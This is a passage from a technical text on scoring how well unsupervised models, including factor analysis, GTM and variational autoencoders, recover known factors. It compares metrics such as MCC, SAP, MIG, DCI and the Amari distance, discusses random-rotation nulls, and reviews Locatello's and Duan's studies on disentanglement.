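The comparison with minor factors also shows that a method can look better than it is when a tester generates data from the same equation that the method assumes. Guttman had proved a lower bound on the number of factors in any correlation matrix that fits the factor analysis equation. Tucker and colleagues applied it to data with three strong major factors. When the data fit the equation, the rule gave exactly three. It gave eight when half of the unwanted variance came from minor factors, and 12 when all of it did. The theorem is correct in each case, since the minor factors are also shared influences, but an experimenter interested in the three major factors would have been badly misled.

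The same caution applies to nonlinear models, such as Simon and colleagues' flows, whose training data met the conditions of their theorem. Testing a method on data that meets its assumptions can expose errors in the training procedure, and it is a sensible place to start because a method that fails there is unlikely to do better elsewhere. But it can't show what happens when the factors act at 80 degrees, or at 60. Building on Tucker's design, a researcher could test this by keeping the factors and the amount of noise fixed, breaking one assumption by increasing amounts, and recording how far recovery falls at each step. Gresele and colleagues partly did this by using random networks with increasing numbers of layers.

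Even the 54 matrices kept some of the method's assumptions. All the influences in them add up, so they contain nothing like the volume of a box, which is a product of its dimensions. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that a version with curved relationships would be more general. Tucker and colleagues also treated each matrix as the exact correlations of a whole population. An analyst with 63 boxes has only estimates of those correlations, and would probably recover the factors less well than the tables suggest.

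## Scoring the match between axes and factors

Tucker and colleagues rotated the fitted axes towards the true factors before scoring them, but testing recovery requires scoring the axes as the method returned them.

Most scores start from a table with one row per axis and one column per factor, where each cell shows how strongly that axis and factor are associated. The tester fills in the table using held-out data, pairs the axes with the factors or picks the largest entries, and reduces the result to one number. That number means little without a null to compare it with, which is the score that arbitrary axes would get. In the formulas below, z_1, …, z_d are the factors, c_1, …, c_m are the axes, and n is the number of held-out observations.

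### The mean correlation coefficient

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 conference papers on nonlinear ICA and a related field, causal representation learning. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), more than used any other score:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_j |corr(z_j, c_π(j))|

Here π assigns a different axis to each factor, and the maximum is over all such assignments. The order, direction and scale of the axes therefore don't affect the score.

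Axes have to be assigned to all the factors together, because two factors may correlate best with the same axis. Suppose length has correlations of 0.70 and 0.60 with two axes, and width has correlations of 0.65 and 0.10 with them. Pairing length with the first axis leaves width with 0.10, for an average of 0.40. Swapping the axes gives 0.60 and 0.65, for an average of about 0.63. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every one.

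Choosing the best pairing also favours correlations that are high by luck. A tester can correct for this by choosing the pairing and signs on half of the held-out data, then measuring the correlations on the other half using the same pairing and signs. Chance correlations then average to zero.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the MCC to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. It also describes how researchers use the score when the factors are unknown, by computing it between two runs of a method with different random initialisations. A high value then means that the runs produced similar axes, but those axes could still be mixtures of factors.

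### A rotation that loses no information

Let length l and width w be independent with variance 1, and suppose a model's axes are length and width turned by an angle θ:

c₁ = l cos θ + w sin θ and c₂ = −l sin θ + w cos θ

At 30 degrees, each axis has a correlation of 0.87 with one factor and 0.50 with the other (ignoring signs), so the MCC is 0.87. At 45 degrees, all four correlations are 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71. But l = c₁ cos θ − c₂ sin θ exactly at every angle, so a linear predictor that uses both axes always has an R² (the share of a factor's variance that it explains) of 1.

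R² from all the axes tests the information claim, and MCC tests the single-axis claim. Neither these nor the scores below test the naming claim, because none of them involves asking people what they would call an axis. An MCC of 0.71 is the lowest value that any rotation of two such factors can produce, though it may look like a moderate success.

### Gaps between the best axis and the runner-up

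Two scores ask whether one axis is clearly the best for each factor. Kumar and colleagues introduced the separated attribute predictability score (SAP) in 2017:

SAP = (1/d) Σ_j (S_(1)j − S_(2)j)

S_ij measures how well axis i alone predicts factor j, using R² for a numerical factor and classification accuracy for a categorical one. S_(1)j and S_(2)j are the largest and second-largest values for factor j. At 30 degrees, the two axes explain 75 and 25 per cent of each factor's variance, so SAP is 0.50. At 45 degrees, they explain equal shares, so SAP is 0.

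The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the same comparison in bits:

MIG = (1/d) Σ_j [I(c_(1); z_j) − I(c_(2); z_j)] / H(z_j)

I(c; z) is the mutual information, the number of bits the axis provides about the factor. H(z_j) is the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify its value. Dividing by the entropy limits the score to 1. For a continuous factor, the tester has to sort the values into bins first, and the choice of bins affects the score. If length and width are Gaussian, then for each factor, one of the 30-degree axes provides about 1.0 bit and the other about 0.2. Twenty equally full bins have an entropy of 4.3 bits, which gives an MIG of about 0.18. A hundred such bins would give about 0.12.

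Both scores measure whether each factor has one main axis, but not whether each axis has only one factor. If one axis is an even mixture of length and width and the other is pure noise, SAP is 0.50, the same as for the 30-degree rotation, even though half of the information is lost. The scores can also be low for good axes. If two axes both follow length exactly, the gap for length is zero. And if thickness and width have a correlation of 0.60, as in Armstrong's boxes, a perfect thickness axis explains 36 per cent of the variance in width, so the SAP for width can't exceed 0.64 even with a perfect width axis.

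### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams proposed a set of three scores, known as DCI, in 2018. The tester trains a predictor of each factor from all the axes and records the importance M_ij of axis i for factor j. In a linear predictor, this could be the absolute size of the weight on the axis. Disentanglement (D) looks at how each axis divides its importance among the factors:

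D_i = 1 − H(p_i)/log d, where p_ij = M_ij / Σ_k M_ik

H is again the entropy. If an axis matters for only one factor, the entropy is zero and D_i is 1. If it matters equally for all of them, D_i is 0. Completeness (C) makes the same calculation for each factor's importance across the axes:

C_j = 1 − H(q_j)/log m, where q_ij = M_ij / Σ_k M_kj

The overall scores D and C are averages of these values, weighted by each axis's share of the total importance for D and each factor's share for C. Informativeness (I) is the predictors' average accuracy, for example their average R². D tests whether each axis captures only one factor, and C tests whether only one axis captures each factor, which together make up the single-axis claim. I tests the information claim. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) describes disentanglement and completeness the other way round, and describes SAP as a comparison between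 the best single axis and a model that uses all the axes. Comparing values from different papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

Disentanglement (D) falls very quickly as axes mix. In the 30-degree example, a linear predictor divides each axis's importance 63 to 37 between the two factors, which gives a D of 0.05. A 10-degree rotation gives a D of 0.39, although its MCC is 0.98. Measuring importance by squared weights raises the 30-degree score to 0.19. Joshi and colleagues found the same sensitivity in simulations, where D was close to zero for any substantial mixing, so scores barely differed between mixed and useless representations.

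More seriously, D and C ignore missing factors. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the factors are independent, and the axes capture some of them perfectly but contain no information about the rest, D and C both approach 1 as the sample grows. No axis is important for a missing factor, so that factor has no weight in either average. If the axes recover three factors out of ten, only informativeness reflects the loss, falling to 0.3. MCC also ignores missing factors if the tester averages over the paired factors instead of dividing by d.

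Axes that match the factors perfectly can also score below the maximum. If one factor is the cube of another, a flexible predictor can use either axis for either factor, which spreads the importance across both axes and lowers D. A similar problem arises when one factor is a combination of others, as base area is of length and width. Two axes can carry all the information about these three factors, but Joshi and colleagues found that none of the scores they tested reflected this.

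### The two classifier scores

The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores are named after the variational autoencoder variants that their inventors were testing. Both require a simulator, or at least data in which the tester can hold one factor fixed.

For the beta-VAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, the tester picks a factor at random and generates pairs of examples that share its value but differ in the others. The model encodes both examples in each pair, and the tester averages the absolute difference on each axis over a batch of pairs. A simple classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score.

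Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score (2018) uses batches in which one factor is fixed. For each batch, the tester divides each axis by its standard deviation over the full data and finds the axis that varies least. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) explains that in a perfect representation, the axis for the fixed factor should have zero variance within the batch. A majority vote over many batches assigns a factor to each axis, and the score is the share of batches for which this assignment gives the right factor. Some papers report the error rate instead.

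Both scores can be perfect when the axes are mixed. In the 30-degree example, fixing length leaves c₁ with a variance of 0.25 and c₂ with 0.75, and fixing width does the reverse. The classifier can identify the fixed factor from which variance is smaller, so with large enough batches it is always right. The same is true for any rotation of less than 45 degrees. At 45 degrees the variances are equal, and accuracy falls to chance, which is 0.5 for two factors. These scores therefore test whether each factor affects the axes in a recognisably different way, which is a weaker claim than the single-axis one.

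### The Amari distance

The Amari distance compares mappings, not data points. Suppose the measurements are x = Bz in terms of the true factors and x = Ac in terms of the learned axes, with as many axes as factors. Then c = Cz, where C = A⁻¹B, and recovery requires C to have exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (2022) gives the formula:

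distance = Σ_i (Σ_j |C_ij| / max_k |C_ik| − 1) + Σ_j (Σ_i |C_ij| / max_k |C_kj| − 1)

Each bracket is zero if its row or column has only one nonzero entry, and grows as the other entries approach the largest one in size. For two factors rotated by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the distance is 4 tan θ.

For curved mappings, Gresele and colleagues use a nonlinear version that compares the true mapping with the learned mapping from measurements back to axes. The product of their Jacobians replaces C at each data point, and the score is the average distance over the data. Simon and colleagues, who used it alongside MCC, note that it is zero only when the model has recovered the factors up to order and stretching. Computing the score requires the derivatives of the true mapping, so it is mainly useful for simulated data.

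A small nonlinear distance is weaker evidence of a match than an exact zero. For example, the harsher twist of GTM's square swaps the two factors inside a disc but not outside it, so each axis follows a single factor near almost every point. Only the thin ring between the two regions adds to the distance. The average distance approaches zero as the ring gets thinner, but the MCC is only about 0.59.

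With Gaussian factors and unlimited data, the two-factor example produces these scores:

| Score | 0 degrees | 30 degrees | 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² from both axes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| SAP | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MIG with 20 bins | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, absolute weights | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Amari distance (0 is best) | 0 | 2.3 | 4 |

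### Stretched and circular factors

Spearman's rank correlation replaces every value with its rank before computing the correlation, so monotone stretching doesn't lower the score as it can with an ordinary correlation. Any axis that always rises with length scores 1. Rotating the axis still lowers the score, to 0.86 at 30 degrees and 0.69 at 45 degrees for Gaussian factors.

Mutual information detects more kinds of relationship than either type of correlation, so it can sometimes score an axis too highly. Suppose an axis records how far a box's length is from the average but not whether the box is longer or shorter than average. If the distribution of lengths is symmetric, both types of correlation between the axis and length are zero. But the axis is missing only one of the 4.3 bits needed to place the length in one of 20 bins, so MIG can still be 0.77 for length.

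Circular factors, such as the direction of a ball from a fixed point, are a problem for all scores based on one axis per factor. Directions of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, but a single axis has to put them at opposite ends or break the circle somewhere else. A model can avoid the break by using two axes, the sine and cosine of the angle. If all directions are equally common, the angle's correlation with its sine is 0.78 in absolute value and its correlation with its cosine is 0. Measuring the angle from a different starting direction can lower the larger absolute correlation to 0.55 without any change in the model or the ball's position.

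Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of about 0.85 for codes with two axes per factor. When they spread each factor over ten axes, the MCC fell to about 0.65, although the axes still determined every factor. Disentanglement stayed near 1 because no axis responded to more than one factor. Completeness is lower, at 0.5 for two factors with two equally important axes each. For a circular factor such as direction, a tester can instead use the sine and cosine of the angle as two targets, treat the pair of axes as one unit, and check whether the pair responds to anything else.

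### Spare axes

When a model has more axes than there are factors, MCC counts only the axes that best match the factors. For example, 12 axes could be spread at 15-degree intervals over the plane of length and width. However they are rotated together, one axis lies within 7.5 degrees of length and another within 7.5 degrees of width, so the MCC is at least 0.99. An analyst without labels would see 12 axes, most of them mixtures of length and width, and have no way to pick out the two good ones.

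Spare axes can also raise the disentanglement score, D. When Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors linearly into a growing number of axes, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many axes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though the axes were still mixtures. They advise using several scores and comparing the model with one that has as many axes as factors.

### Correlated factors

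Correlation between the factors can make a fixed mixture look better. Take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let each axis be one factor plus ε times the other. Joshi and colleagues show that each axis then has a correlation with its own factor of

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.96 when ρ is 0.6, and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. By the formula, it approaches 1 only as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1, whereas *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that it reaches 1 for linear mixtures of this kind. The paper is right, though, that a high MCC is unconvincing when the factors are strongly correlated.

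Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX, which tests whether an axis still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. In a simulation with three related factors, an axis that followed only the first had R² values of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.80 with the three. After the researchers mixed the other two factors into the axis, the values were 0.94, 0.54 and 0.66, so by R² the mixed axis looks less affected by the unwanted factors than the original. T-MEX averaged 0.12 errors for the original axis and 2.00 for the mixed one, out of a possible three. However, because each test returns only yes or no, a large enough sample can make a trivial dependence on an unwanted factor count as much as a serious one.

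For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R² instead of MCC. This is sensible for checking whether the axes preserve the factors up to a linear mixture. But R² is 1 for every rotation of the factors, so it can't show whether any single axis matches a factor.

### What arbitrary axes would score

Random axes score above zero on MCC because some of them correlate with the factors by chance. Joshi and colleagues put the expected score for m random axes and n observations at roughly √(2 ln m / n) or more when there are many more axes than factors. They report an MCC of 0.83 for random axes when there were half as many axes as observations, and call MCC unreliable when there are more than a tenth as many axes as observations.

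That ratio is a poor guide on its own. The formula gives 0.48 for 10 axes and 20 observations but only 0.08 for 1,000 axes and 2,000 observations, even though the ratio is the same. It is safer to compute the null for the actual data by shuffling the rows of the factor table, which breaks every link between axes and factors but keeps the sample size and the number of axes the same.

Beating the shuffled data shows that the axes contain information about the factors, but not that the axes themselves are special. For that, the tester needs to keep the fitted space and replace only its axes:

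1. Transform the fitted axes so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Multiply them by a random rotation matrix.
3. Pair the new axes with the factors and compute the score exactly as before.
4. Repeat many times, and record how often the rotated axes score at least as well as the originals.

For two independent factors that the space encodes perfectly, the average MCC over random rotations is 0.90, so the 30-degree axes, at 0.87, score below average. About 40 per cent of random rotations score above 0.95, and the original axes would need an MCC above 0.999 to beat 95 per cent of all random rotations. With more factors, a random axis usually mixes more of them, so the average MCC falls and the comparison becomes more informative.

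A null built from random rotations can be too easy to beat. If the model has several empty axes, random rotations mix them with the useful ones and lower the null scores, so the tester should rotate only the axes that carry information. If the factors are correlated, the rotated axes, which are uncorrelated with each other, can't match them all exactly. The null also leaves out twists and other curved changes of coordinates, which can fit the data just as well.

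### Scores for visual maps

Researchers who use GTM for visualisation usually check whether the map preserves neighbourhoods or distances. Two common scores for neighbourhoods are trustworthiness, which falls when points that are close on the map are far apart in the data, and continuity, which falls when neighbours in the data end up apart on the map. For n points and the k nearest neighbours of each, trustworthiness is

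T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ_i Σ_j (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum covers points j that are among i's k nearest neighbours on the map but not in the data, and r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the data. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the data swapped.

A score that combines trustworthiness and continuity, like one based on distances, stays the same when the map is rotated, because every point keeps its neighbours. In Gaspar's comparison, GTM scored at least 0.87 on this combined measure for all 12 data sets, and 0.98 for the Swiss roll. Rotation changes the axes but not the score, so these high scores are not evidence that GTM's axes match any factor.

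### Disagreement on real models

The choice of score can change which model looks best. Simon and colleagues trained three VAE variants ten times each on 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a coloured room. One variant, FactorVAE, had the highest averages for disentanglement (0.68) and MIG (0.30) but the lowest for both classifier scores, including the FactorVAE score. Another, β-TCVAE, had the highest averages for both classifier scores and SAP. These rankings are uncertain. β-TCVAE's disentanglement score had a standard deviation of 0.30 across runs, but its average was only 0.02 below FactorVAE's.

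*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found a different split between the metrics on the same images, using three runs per model. The variant DIP-VAE-II scored highest on DCI (0.87) and the FactorVAE score (1.00), while beta-VAE scored highest on MIG (0.17) and SAP (0.22). In Simon and colleagues' runs, beta-VAE averaged only 0.07 on SAP. The two studies may have used different training settings or versions of SAP, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

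We should expect some disagreement between metrics, since axes rotated by 30 degrees get a FactorVAE score of 1.00 but a disentanglement score of 0.05. Publishing the full table of associations between axes and factors would let readers see which factors an axis mixes, which an average score can't show.

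## Results of unsupervised image models on known factors

Most neural networks that researchers have scored against known factors learn from the pixels of computer-generated pictures.

The usual starting point is dSprites, a set of black-and-white pictures of one flat shape on an empty background. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) lists its five factors as shape (3 values), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The set contains one picture for every combination, 737,280 in all. 3DShapes shows a solid object in a room. Its six factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object (10 values each) and the object's size (8), shape (4) and rotation (15), which give 480,000 combinations.

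Every combination of factor values occurs equally often, so the factors are exactly independent. Complete sets of combinations make scoring easier, but they also favour methods that look for independent axes.

Some of the factors are hard to represent on a single axis. Rotation in dSprites covers the full circle, and the colours in 3DShapes come from a circle of hues. The squares in dSprites also look the same after a quarter turn, so a square's image doesn't determine its angle.

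### The VAE objective

The encoder of a VAE turns a picture x into two numbers for each latent axis j, a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. The model draws a value for each axis from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder turns these values back into a picture. Training maximises the average over all pictures of

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

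The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this picture, and p(z) is the prior, a standard Gaussian with independent axes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. Here it equals

½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

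An axis with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture has no KL penalty, but its values are noise and give the decoder no information about the picture. An axis that places a picture at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3. Training therefore uses an axis only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than the penalty, and VAEs often leave several axes unused. The full objective, the reconstruction term minus the penalty, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

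### What the variants add

Beta-VAE multiplies the divergence by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the penalty for the axis in the example is 9.2 instead of 2.3. Higgins and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. They expected the larger penalty to limit how much information the axes could carry and to push them towards the independent prior, so that factors with different effects on the picture would end up on different axes. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on information and gradually loosens it, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.

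The average divergence is the sum of two parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the information that the latent values carry about the picture, and q(z) is the distribution of latent values over all pictures together. Beta-VAE penalises both parts, including the information needed to redraw the picture. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) had already reported that models with high disentanglement scores often produced blurry reconstructions. Kim and Mnih argued that penalising this information was neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' beta-TCVAE instead add a penalty on the total correlation:

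KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j))

Total correlation is zero exactly when the axes are independent. For two Gaussian axes with a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.22. FactorVAE estimates it by training a second network to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, while beta-TCVAE calculates an approximation from each batch of training pictures. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the latent variables towards the identity matrix.

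The first results were encouraging. For example, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* reported that a VAE with β = 4 separated the factors and coped well with test data far outside its training range. The pressure towards independence, which many researchers credited, can't fully explain this, because independent Gaussian axes of equal variance still have zero total correlation after any rotation. The early papers also left open how to find a good model without labels. As Locatello and colleagues point out, a high score for one setting and one random seed proves only that such a model exists.

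### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared the six methods (beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and the two DIP-VAEs) on seven data sets: dSprites, three versions of it with random colours or backgrounds, 3DShapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB. For each method and data set, they trained models at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each, where the seed determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. Every model had the same network design and ten latent axes, and they fixed all the settings in advance. They evaluated the models with six scores, including MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement.

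No method was consistently best, and the methods' ranges of scores overlapped heavily. On average, knowing the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and knowing both the method and the penalty strength explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. The balance varied between data sets, as these shares of the variance in DCI disentanglement show:

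| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 71% | 89% | 11% |
| 3DShapes | 21% | 78% | 22% |
| dSprites | 41% | 77% | 23% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 69% | 31% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 21% | 42% | 58% |

These percentages also depend on the range of strengths tested. A narrower range would have reduced the share due to settings and made the seed look more important.

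The study also found that the penalties did not make the encoder's means independent, and people normally use these means as the axes. The penalties mostly act on the noisy samples. As the penalty increased, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, but that of the means generally rose, except in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. Noise can hide a correlation almost completely. For example, if the means on two axes are perfectly correlated, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each axis, the samples have a correlation of only about 0.01.

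The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, which is the most discouraging result for an analyst who has none. Reconstruction error, the divergence, the full objective and the total correlation had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues then tried choosing the method and strength on a data set with labels and applying them elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model with a new seed 80.7 per cent of the time on the same data set with the same score, but only 59.3 per cent of the time on a different data set. When both the data set and the score changed, it did so 54.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

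They also tested whether a classifier needs fewer labelled examples when it is trained on representations with higher disentanglement scores, by comparing its accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000. Higher scores didn't reliably predict that it would need fewer examples.

All the models used convolutional networks of one size, so a different architecture might have done better. But the factors were independent and evenly distributed, which should have made recovery easier than on most real data.

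### Why VAEs align their axes at all

A VAE's axes mix factors less arbitrarily from seed to seed than one might expect from its round Gaussian prior, which allows any rotation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to a simplification in the encoder, which gives each axis its own noise level but doesn't allow the noise on different axes to be correlated. This means the posterior, q(z | x), has a diagonal covariance matrix. Researchers had adopted this design for convenience.

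A simplified calculation shows how it affects the axes. Suppose that the noise is small, the decoder is nearly linear around one picture, and J_j is the column of its Jacobian for axis j. Noise with variance σ_j² on that axis increases the squared reconstruction error by σ_j²‖J_j‖². The divergence term, however, rewards larger values of σ_j. The best compromise gives each axis a noise level inversely proportional to ‖J_j‖. Apart from constants, the cost that remains is

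β Σ_j ln‖J_j‖

Rotating the latent axes changes the lengths of the columns of the Jacobian J but not the volume they span. For a fixed volume, the sum of the log lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. If the posterior could have any covariance, the noise would adjust to the rotated axes, and the penalty would be β ln √det(JᵀJ) for every rotation. The penalty with a diagonal covariance exceeds this by β times Gresele and colleagues' contrast.

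For example, suppose changes in length and width move a picture's pixels in perpendicular directions, at rates of 4 and 1. When the axes are length and width, the sum is ln 4 + ln 1 = 1.39. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have length 2.92 and the sum rises to 2.14, so training favours the unmixed axes. But if both rates were 1, the rotated columns would also be perpendicular, and the sum would be zero before and after the rotation. PCA has the same limitation, since it can't distinguish between directions of equal variance.

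Alignment therefore requires factors that act in perpendicular directions and with different strengths. Duan and colleagues argue that the strengths will usually differ, because moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it. Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result in 2022. As Simon and colleagues summarise it, a diagonal posterior pushes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian to be perpendicular. When there is little noise, the decoder nearly inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become perpendicular too.

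### Removing the diagonal posterior

Simon and colleagues point out that normalizing flows are under the same pressure towards independent axes as VAEs but don't usually separate factors. To test the explanation more directly, they trained one beta-VAE with the usual diagonal posterior and another with a posterior produced by a normalizing flow, which allowed the noise on different axes to be correlated. The objective and the rest of the network were the same. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

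| Score | 3DShapes, diagonal | 3DShapes, flow | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| SAP | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Beta-VAE score | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |

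All ten averages fell. The drop in DCI disentanglement on 3DShapes is far larger than chance would explain with ten seeds, but the drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites could easily be due to chance. A more flexible posterior should match the prior better, so if independence alone separated the factors, the scores should have risen. The experiment is good evidence that the diagonal posterior matters, but weaker evidence that perpendicularity is the only reason, because a flow posterior can also change how training proceeds and which value of β works best.

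Even with the diagonal posterior, the axes recovered the dSprites factors poorly. Beta-TCVAE had the best average DCI disentanglement, at 0.30, and the best average MIG, at 0.18. The awkward factors, shape and rotation, can't account for such low scores, because a model that put horizontal position, vertical position and size on separate, clean axes and learned nothing about shape or rotation would have an MIG of about 0.5. The higher scores on 3DShapes are consistent with the explanation based on perpendicular directions, because the floor, wall and object colours affect separate pixels. But the standard deviation of 0.30 shows that separation on 3DShapes still depended heavily on the seed.

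### Choosing a model by agreement between runs

Duan and colleagues offered a way to choose models without labels. If the data and the diagonal posterior determine the axes, successful runs should all return the same ones, up to order and direction. Runs that fail should each return a different mixture. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), therefore scores each model by its agreement with others:

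1. Train many models with the same settings but different seeds.
2. For a pair of models, measure the similarity between every axis of one and every axis of the other. The main version predicts each axis of one model from all the axes of the other and uses the absolute weights.
3. For each axis that isn't switched off, square its largest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities. Average the results over both models' axes.
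4. Give each model the median of its scores against the others.

Two models with the same two axes score 1. The score falls to 0.55 if one model's axes are rotated 30 degrees from the other's, and to 0.35 if they are rotated 45 degrees.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites and 3DShapes. UDR's ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that need labels, or 0.60 when models were also compared across settings. The average correlation among the four scores was only slightly higher, at 0.67. However, UDR's correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 across three methods, two data sets and several versions of UDR. Comparing each model with only five others worked reasonably well.

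UDR improves on the unsupervised measures that Locatello and colleagues tried, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge its limits. It can't detect a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model would have a similar representation. It also doesn't penalise missing factors, and models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than those that learn all of them.

More basically, runs can agree on the wrong axes. These models may agree because they all favour perpendicular directions, just as GTM runs may agree because they all start from PCA. For example, a tester might want to recover length and width from boxes described by their length, width and base area. Every run could instead return curved versions of overall size and elongation, which change the data in perpendicular directions, and still score a perfect 1.

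Duan and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. People can describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a score based on labels penalises a model that learns the description the tester didn't choose. This criticism is fair, but an analyst who uses UDR still has to find out which description the model has learned.

Even after UDR, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) described model selection without labels as an open problem. It proposed another ranking method, supporting it with results on downstream tasks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of Locatello's study, stressed that even label-based scores differ systematically in what they measure as disentanglement.

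### When the factors are correlated

A penalty on total correlation can favour the wrong axes when the factors are correlated. Suppose length and width are Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. Axes that match these factors have a total correlation of 0.22, while the mixtures a and b have a total correlation of zero. Increasing the penalty therefore favours the mixtures more.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tested the six methods from Locatello's study on five correlated versions of dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm. In each version, the researchers linked one pair of factors by a linear relationship with added noise and left the other factors uniform. They trained each method with six settings and five seeds. The methods did not separate the correlated factors.

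The same models could handle combinations of factors absent from the training data, although the researchers judged this only by inspection. So a model can capture information about the factors without giving each one its own axis. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the study's two proposed remedies. One adds weak supervision during training, and the other uses some labelled data to correct the mixed axes afterwards. Both use information about the factors, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

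### Natural images and newer models

Photographs rarely come with a complete list of factors, so testers can't calculate most of the scores for them. Computer-drawn sets can also have incomplete labels. Duan and colleagues used a set of car pictures labelled by car model (199 of them) and rotation (24) but not by colour, which also varied. They changed one latent value at a time and inspected the resulting pictures. The factors looked better separated in the models that UDR ranked highly, but people who inspect pictures this way can miss slight changes in a second factor. Duan and colleagues also report that UDR ranked models well on two sets of photographs, CelebA (faces) and ImageNet (everyday objects and scenes).

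VAEs also do worse on detailed photographs, because the divergence term penalises the information needed for sharp reconstructions. Simon and colleagues suggest adding a perpendicularity penalty to other generative models instead, including diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They say enforcing the penalty efficiently on high-dimensional data is still an open problem. Their 2026 image experiments used only dSprites and 3DShapes.

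*DiffSDA* (2025) applies diffusion to sequences such as video and claims to separate factors in real-world data. It says earlier diffusion methods for single images handle real-world pictures but do not divide the latent space into factors. Methods for sequences usually separate what stays constant in a clip, such as a person's identity, from what changes, such as their movements. This division is coarser than one axis per factor, because identity alone includes face shape, hair colour and other features. These methods also need to know which frames belong to the same clip, and a collection of separate photographs doesn't provide that information.

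## Naming axes when the true factors are unknown

An analyst who doesn't know the true factors can't compute a recovery score, but can still test whether refitting the model returns the same axis and whether the axis's name predicts cases that weren't used to choose the name. Armstrong's invented names, such as "compactness" and "impressiveness", were never tested on such cases.

### Keeping the axes that return

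In a single fit, the direction of an axis can depend on the random seed or on a few unusual data points. Refitting with new seeds can reveal only the first problem, because every run uses the same data. The analyst therefore also refits the model to random halves of the data or to samples drawn with replacement. For a GTM, some runs should start from random weights instead of PCA.

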